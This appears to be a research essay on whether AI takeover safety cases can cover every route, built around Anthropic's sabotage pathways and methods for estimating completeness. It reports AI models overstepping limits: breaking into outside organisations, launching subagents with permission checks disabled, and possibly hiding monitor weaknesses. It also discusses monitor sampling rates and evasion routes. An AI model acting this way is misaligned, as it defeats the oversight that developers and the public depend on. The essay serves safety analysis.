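| A new method lets a model fail a sabotage test less than half as often as Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview did not meet this in the same SHADE-Arena runs |
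| A new model has at least five times as much reinforcement learning, or pretraining gains worth five times the computing power | Hard for outsiders to check, because companies usually keep these figures secret |

Any one circumstance is enough to put the February report in doubt, and the first arose within two months. Anthropic found that capability had increased more between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview than between previous releases, so it gave less weight to its experience with older models and wrote a new assessment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* likewise limits the February report, and METR's own conclusions about it, to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. According to figures that 新智元 credits to a social media user, two later models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, scored 161.29 and 162.79 on a general index of capability, compared with 158.91 for Mythos Preview.

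The two circumstances based on sabotage tests are much harder to meet. Opus 4.6 failed nearly all the SHADE-Arena runs with long reasoning, so a model would have to succeed in more than half of them to halve that failure rate. A model that went from almost never succeeding to a 45% success rate would meet neither, although it would be far better at hiding what it was doing. Anthropic presented 60% as a score that would clearly be cause for concern. It didn't promise that lower scores were safe, but a reader could easily assume they were.

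The April assessment of Mythos Preview replaced the list with a general statement that Anthropic would probably redo its analysis for new training runs that could change its conclusion. This lets the company respond to things it did not foresee. But outsiders can no longer check a new model against published numbers and object if Anthropic keeps relying on an old safety case.

### When a developer can no longer rule a capability out

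Some developers treat a capability as present when they cannot show that it is absent. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI similarly restricted work on Astra before confirming that the model had reached its Critical cyber threshold. With this approach, some safeguards will turn out to have been unnecessary, but the developer does not have to prove either presence or absence, which is useful when tests are ambiguous and the harm would be severe.

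Extra safeguards against users do little about a model that might itself be misaligned. For that risk, developers can fall back on evidence that the model is not inclined to do harm and that monitoring would catch it if it tried. Anthropic moved much of the way toward relying on such evidence within two months. In February it already accepted that some of its models met its misalignment threshold, and it used limits on their abilities as one part of the argument that they would not commit catastrophic sabotage. By April it thought that Mythos Preview might be able to do everything the pathways required, given enough computing power, nobody watching, and the chance to fail and try again. Opus 4.6's weak ability to support itself had been a mitigating factor on the escape pathway, but Anthropic no longer listed this factor for Mythos Preview.

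The inability argument was left with only the claim that the model could not do these things covertly and reliably. The other two arguments depend on that claim, because a model that hides well can pass an alignment assessment and get past a monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK institute's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

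## How could anyone know that the list of routes is complete?

Even if a developer shows beyond doubt that its model cannot follow any of the listed routes to takeover, the model might still take over by a route that nobody listed. This is the completeness problem. The blocking-set calculation represents this possibility by *u*, which tests of the listed routes do not lower. If better tests cut the bound for the listed routes from 0.17 to 0.001 and *u* stayed at 0.05, the total would be 0.051, nearly all of it from routes that nobody had examined.

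An omission from the list matters more if someone is looking for it. Suppose one of a house's 100 windows is unlocked. A gust of wind that hits one window at random has a 1% chance of hitting the unlocked one, but a burglar who tries every window will find it. An AI system seeking power would be more like the burglar. If it was better than its assessors at finding routes, it might even use one they did not know existed.

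### The same problem in nuclear engineering

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents from a list of the ways they could happen. Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They used fault trees to work out how each system could fail. The team then calculated the probability of each sequence and added up the results, so the total left out any accident that was missing from the trees.

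A committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study in 1978. It concluded that nobody could make such trees mathematically complete, but that engineers could try to show, with reasonable assurance, that anything they had left out would add only a little to the risk. The committee was not convinced that the study was right to treat fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people as negligible. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle had set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and knocked out many of its safety systems.

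Six months after the committee reported, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. Rasmussen's team had considered stuck valves but paid much less attention to operators who turn down a safety system that is working. An accident can therefore begin on a listed branch and continue in a way nobody listed. A very similar sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier and ended harmlessly. Lewis's committee had recommended studying such near misses, and the Commission set up a programme to do so in 1979.

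The Commission's later guidance, from 2009, calls the problem *completeness uncertainty* and distinguishes omissions that analysts know about from those that nobody has recognised. Analysts can deal with a known omission by estimating the most it could add to the risk, or by limiting the decision to what they did analyse. They cannot calculate the effect of an unrecognised one, so the guidance relies on safety margins, several layers of defence and monitoring of how the plant performs. For an AI developer, the layers of defence and the monitoring would belong to a control argument, leaving an inability argument with only the safety margin.

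### What Anthropic claims about its list

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the pilot assessment behind Anthropic's first list of pathways took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. That much work makes an obvious omission less likely. Anthropic (2025) still declined to argue that the list was sufficient. It made what it called a narrower claim, that its evidence could also address any other sabotage pathway that posed severe risks.

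In February 2026 Anthropic again declined to argue that its list was sufficient. It reworded its claim to say that its pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and call for similar mitigations, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". It also called the pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each one would give reasonably high assurance overall.

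One possible argument is that the pathways are bottlenecks. Anthropic expects nearly all the risk to pass through one of its intermediate outcomes or a similar one, just as a burglar who wants the jewels upstairs has to climb the stairs, whichever window he used. If this is true, Anthropic does not have to list every way of reaching those outcomes. Another possible argument treats the eight pathways as a sample, so that success against them suggests success against the rest. The bottleneck argument is stronger, but it needs a reason to think that there is no way around those outcomes.

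The wording about similar mitigations also makes the claim hard to test. If somebody thinks of a new pathway that Anthropic's monitoring would stop, it counts as covered. If the monitoring would fail, Anthropic can still say that the pathway belongs to the small remainder.

In August Anthropic added a separate term for uncovered pathways to its risk equation and argued that the term was low because its threat modelling was sufficient. This was a bolder claim than it had made in February. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the argument unsatisfying. In its author's reading, Anthropic is in effect saying that it tried hard to think of pathways and these were the best it could come up with.

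Thezvi considers the list useful and necessary, but denies that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else. The eight pathways would be good evidence about unlisted ones only if they were a "held out test set", meaning examples that the designers of the safeguards had not seen, and Anthropic had already thought about how to handle them. This is a strong objection to treating the pathways as a sample, but it has less force against the bottleneck argument, which does not depend on how Anthropic chose its examples.

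A developer could create such a test by finalizing its safeguards and then asking outsiders for new pathways. Even a perfect result would prove little if only a few pathways had been tested. If the safeguards handled all eight new pathways, for example, the developer could be 95% confident only that the safeguards would fail on fewer than about 31% of such pathways (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). That figure assumes that the outsiders' ideas are a random sample of all the pathways, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

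### How Anthropic's list has changed

| Assessment | Main model | Pathways | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 9 | first list |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | leaks removed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | sabotage at other AI developers and in governments removed |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 8 | both restored |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | 8 | none |

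The pathway that disappeared in February was a model posting Anthropic's internal messages, strategy documents or code on the open internet. Anthropic counted this as a catastrophic risk only because it assumed that its work makes catastrophe less likely, and that harming the company therefore makes catastrophe more likely. In 2025 Anthropic called leaks the least well mitigated of its nine pathways and the most likely to cause a significant incident, but also the furthest from catastrophe.

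Anthropic's staff were still using Claude heavily in February, so a change in deployment does not explain the removal of leaks. The company more likely changed its mind about what belonged on the list. Leaks were the only pathway it had rated low on both frequency and complexity, so the list lost its clearest example of harm from a single simple act. An inability argument is least able to rule out that kind of harm.

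The other changes followed from how Anthropic released its models. Anthropic left out the two pathways in April because it had given Mythos Preview only to a small group of outside customers. It restored them in June, when it released Fable 5 to the public and acknowledged that this opened new pathways to harm. In the nuclear guidance's terms, these were known omissions, and Anthropic explained the one in April.

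In ten months, Anthropic never added a pathway that was missing from its 2025 list. The list may have been nearly complete from the start, or the company may have kept considering the same kinds of pathway.

New ideas did appear within the listed pathways. The pathway on poisoned training data originally covered the training of later models in general. In April, Anthropic also considered a model that poisons the training data of a future automated monitor. It thought this poisoned data would be much easier to create, and that its own review of monitor training data is usually less strict. It lowered its grade for data review and related safeguards on this pathway from moderate to weak. The original list had included the pathway but missed an important variant of it, as with the operators at Three Mile Island.

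The risks that the list is supposed to cover have changed too. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the possible causes of harm. In April, it excluded "honest mistakes" but repeated its claim to cover the vast majority of *relevant* risk, which had become easier to defend because it covered fewer risks.

Real incidents offer a rough test of the list because nobody chose them to fit it. Claude models broke into outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and none of the eight pathways describes what happened. The damage was far short of a catastrophe, so the break-ins do not refute a claim about catastrophic risk. But they are evidence against the idea that similar mitigations would catch whatever is missing from the list, since nobody was checking those transcripts for real break-ins.

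Thezvi points out that most of the harm in the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, including damage to the training process, was incidental. Many of Anthropic's pathways seem to thezvi to require "cartoonish" villainy by comparison. Anthropic had partly anticipated that a model could cause harm without malicious aims. In April it considered that a model might set up a rogue deployment just to get around a permission limit. In September it reported that its monitoring had caught very rare cases of Mythos 5.1 launching subordinate agents with permission checks disabled to finish users' tasks. A developer that considered only scheming models could list the right outcome but look for the wrong warning signs.

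### Dividing up all the possibilities

One remedy is to replace a list of examples with classes that cover every case by definition. For any attempted takeover that succeeds, we can ask whether people who could have stopped it noticed in time, and if they did, whether they tried. This gives three classes:

- *unnoticed*: nobody able to stop it noticed in time;
- *unstoppable*: people noticed and tried to stop it, but failed;
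- *tolerated*: people noticed in time and did not try to stop it.

Every successful takeover falls into one of these classes, including those that nobody has imagined. The division also shows that some routes may require less skill than assumed. An unnoticed takeover might not require skill at concealment, since the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for seven months without any attempt to hide it. The third class, in which people tolerate the takeover, might require no unusual skill. People might do so because they depend on the system, because they want it to win, or because each of them expects somebody else to act. A gradual transfer of power also belongs in this class, even though no system attempts it.

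Sorting routes into classes does not show that any route is closed. To rule out the unstoppable class, a developer would still have to know every kind of force that a system could use. Anthropic's division of risk into covered pathways, uncovered pathways and engineered misalignment has the same limit. It is complete by definition, but putting uncovered pathways in a separate class provides no evidence about how dangerous they are.

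### Working backwards from the loss

Safety engineers often start with the harm and work back to its causes, as Barrett and colleagues had expected DeepMind to do. One such method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The analyst names the losses to prevent, then draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. The analyst next asks how each control action could be unsafe, and finally why that might happen.

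Suppose the loss is that people can no longer take back control of an AI agent, and one control action is for an engineer to revoke its access. STPA considers four ways in which this could go wrong:

- the engineer does not revoke access when it is necessary;
- the engineer revokes it when doing so causes harm, for example because a hospital now depends on the agent;
- the engineer revokes it too late, after the agent has copied its weights elsewhere;
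- the engineer restores access too soon, before anyone has found the flaw that the agent planted.

The analyst does not have to guess the agent's plan to find these problems. An STPA diagram of Anthropic's misconfigured tests could have shown that nobody able to stop a test was receiving information about what the model was doing to real systems. An analyst could have seen that gap without ever imagining that a model might mistake the internet for a simulation. The method can also cover a gradual transfer of power, if the diagram includes voters, employers and governments as well as the developer.

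The list can again be incomplete at the last step of STPA, because revoking access can go wrong in four ways but each has no fixed number of causes. An engineer might fail to act because the monitor missed something, because an alert arrived at night, or because the agent had talked a colleague into delaying. The diagram can also go out of date if the agent recruits an ally or obtains a new account, since this adds a connection that the analyst did not draw. STPA is therefore better at finding weak points in human oversight than at establishing the limits of how a capable system could exploit them.

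### Comparing independent lists

Two teams could also list routes separately and see how much their lists overlap. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one team lists 12 routes and the other lists 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 14 (12 + 10 − 8). The first team found 8 of the second team's 10 routes, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the routes that exist, its 12 routes imply a total of 15:

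12 × 10 / 8 = 15

This suggests that only one route is missing. But the estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every route was equally easy to find, and neither assumption is realistic. Both teams have probably read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the same risk reports, so they will list the same famous routes. This increases the overlap, which lowers the estimated total.

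To see how large the error could be, suppose that all 8 shared routes came from the same well-known books. Without them, the first team found 4 routes, the second found 2, and none appeared on both lists. The formula would now divide by zero, because two lists with no overlap give no upper limit on how many routes there are. A common correction for small samples adds one to each number and then subtracts one from the result:

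(4 + 1) × (2 + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = 14

Adding the 8 famous routes brings the total to 22, with 8 missing from the lists instead of 1. An estimate from so little data is very unreliable, but the same lists that looked nearly complete could also be missing many routes.

A route that no human can think of would appear on neither list, so the method could not count it. The result also depends on how the teams divide up routes, since one team might count bribing and blackmailing an official as two routes and the other as one. Even a correct count would not measure risk, because a single missing route might be the easiest to follow.

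Independent searches are still worth doing for the routes they find. The external reviewers of DeepMind's case looked for routes themselves and found two that involved no scheming. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misalignment could spread between AI systems while they are in use, and notes that most companies' reports do not explicitly discuss this. Long-term memory could make this spread more likely.

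Anthropic has also had a METR staff member search for weaknesses in its monitoring. According to thezvi, this person found several that were new to the company, but none as severe as those it already knew about. Anthropic's own list was therefore incomplete. A useful search would continue until new teams with different backgrounds stopped finding anything important. AI models could help, but models trained on much the same text have a severe form of the shared-reading problem, and a misaligned model might leave out the best route.

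### Finding a requirement that every route shares

A developer could avoid listing routes altogether if it could show that every takeover, by any route, requires some capability that its model lacks. The bound would then have only two terms:

P(takeover) ≤ P(model has the capability) + P(some route does not require it)

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has the capability and a 10% chance that some route does not require it. The total is 12%, and further tests of the model can remove at most 2 percentage points. The developer has replaced the question of whether its list is complete with the question of whether the capability is necessary. This is progress because people can challenge one claim about necessity more easily than they can search for unknown routes.

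Planning and concealment are the best candidates, since seven of the eight listed routes require both. But an unlisted route might not. A takeover by overwhelming force would not need concealment once it had begun, and a human ally could do much of the planning. To cover unlisted routes, the argument has to start from the definition of a takeover. Because a takeover has to last, a system that takes over against opposition must be able to keep its power while people try to remove it. This requirement is too broad to test directly.

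Anthropic argues in its August assessment that its models lack strong covert capabilities, which comes close to relying on a requirement that the routes share. Thezvi thinks current models probably do lack these capabilities, but would not feel very assured even if this were certain, because there are ways to cause harm without being covert.

### Evidence that does not depend on a list

Experience of using a model, such as the weeks of public use that partly reassured METR about Opus 4.6, is evidence about all routes, including unlisted ones. If an unlisted route were easy, quick and conspicuous, somebody would probably have seen signs of it by then. Experience is much weaker evidence about a slow route, or one that a model would follow only after it had more power.

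Monitoring can also look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Anthropic's monitors look for several kinds of misconduct, including anything that contributes to the eight pathways. Thezvi wants them to also flag anything they don't understand, and wants every output to have some chance of random review, however harmless it seems. Anthropic samples 0.02% of all internal traffic, though not consistently. At that rate, a model could take about 3,500 steps outside the more closely monitored areas before the chance that at least one had been sampled reached 50%.

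A higher rate would cost more, and a monitor would still have to recognise that something is odd. But this is the closest equivalent to what the nuclear guidance recommends for unrecognised risks. It makes the safety case depend on control as well as inability.

### Can a list hold for a smarter system?

A sceptic might accept that all these methods find more routes but deny that they could ever bound what a system much smarter than its assessors can do. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing how. If he listed every attack he could think of and prepared a defence to each, he would still lose, because the grandmaster would choose an attack that was not on the list. Adding more beginners would make the list longer, but the grandmaster would still win. On this view, *u* for a superintelligent system could be close to 1 even if the list of remaining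 worries looks short.

The analogy is imperfect because the grandmaster starts with the same pieces as the beginner, whereas an AI system may start with very little and faces physical limits however clever it is. But assessors would have to know which limits it could not get around. Current models already find workarounds that people did not plan for, as Mythos 5 did during the misconfigured tests.

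The best reply is that the objection holds for much smarter systems but not for weaker ones. People have searched for routes to takeover for over twenty years, and they probably found the easy ones first. An undiscovered route is likely to be obscure or complicated, so it probably requires at least as much planning and reliability as the listed ones. The system also has to find a route before it can deliberately follow it. If its assessors are better at finding routes than it is, they have probably found any that it would find.

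For Claude Opus 4, this reply was convincing. Anthropic found in 2025 that the model made clear errors on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It sometimes got two-digit sums wrong, and it tried to receive payments into accounts it had made up. Almost any route to takeover, listed or not, would need a more capable system. There is still some evidence of this kind for later models. thezvi reports that when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the main weaknesses of its monitoring, neither mentioned the ones the company considered most important. The models may have failed to think of them, but a model that planned to use a weakness would also have had a reason not to mention it.

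The reply is weaker for harm that takes only one simple act, and so was Anthropic's case against its listed pathways. A model could also follow a route by accident, without having discovered it. A single act is unlikely to amount to a takeover, but it could remove the safeguard that was blocking one.

The reply also weakens each time a model gains one of the missing abilities. By April 2026 Anthropic could no longer rule out any pathway just by limiting Mythos Preview's access, and the main inability it still claimed was that the model could not act covertly and reliably. That inability blocks an unlisted route only if the route requires covert and reliable action. A route that people would tolerate, or that nobody was watching, might require neither secrecy nor reliability.

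The reply fails completely once an AI system is better than its assessors at finding routes, which may happen in some fields before others. This has begun in software security, where OpenAI's Astra found flaws that nobody had reported. A developer can no longer assume that its own experts have found every way into its computers that such a model could find. The developer might still know more than the model about how its staff would react to a suspicious request, or how a government would respond to an attack. To keep relying on the reply, it would have to compare its experts with the model in each field, by having both search the same system for weaknesses and seeing which found more.
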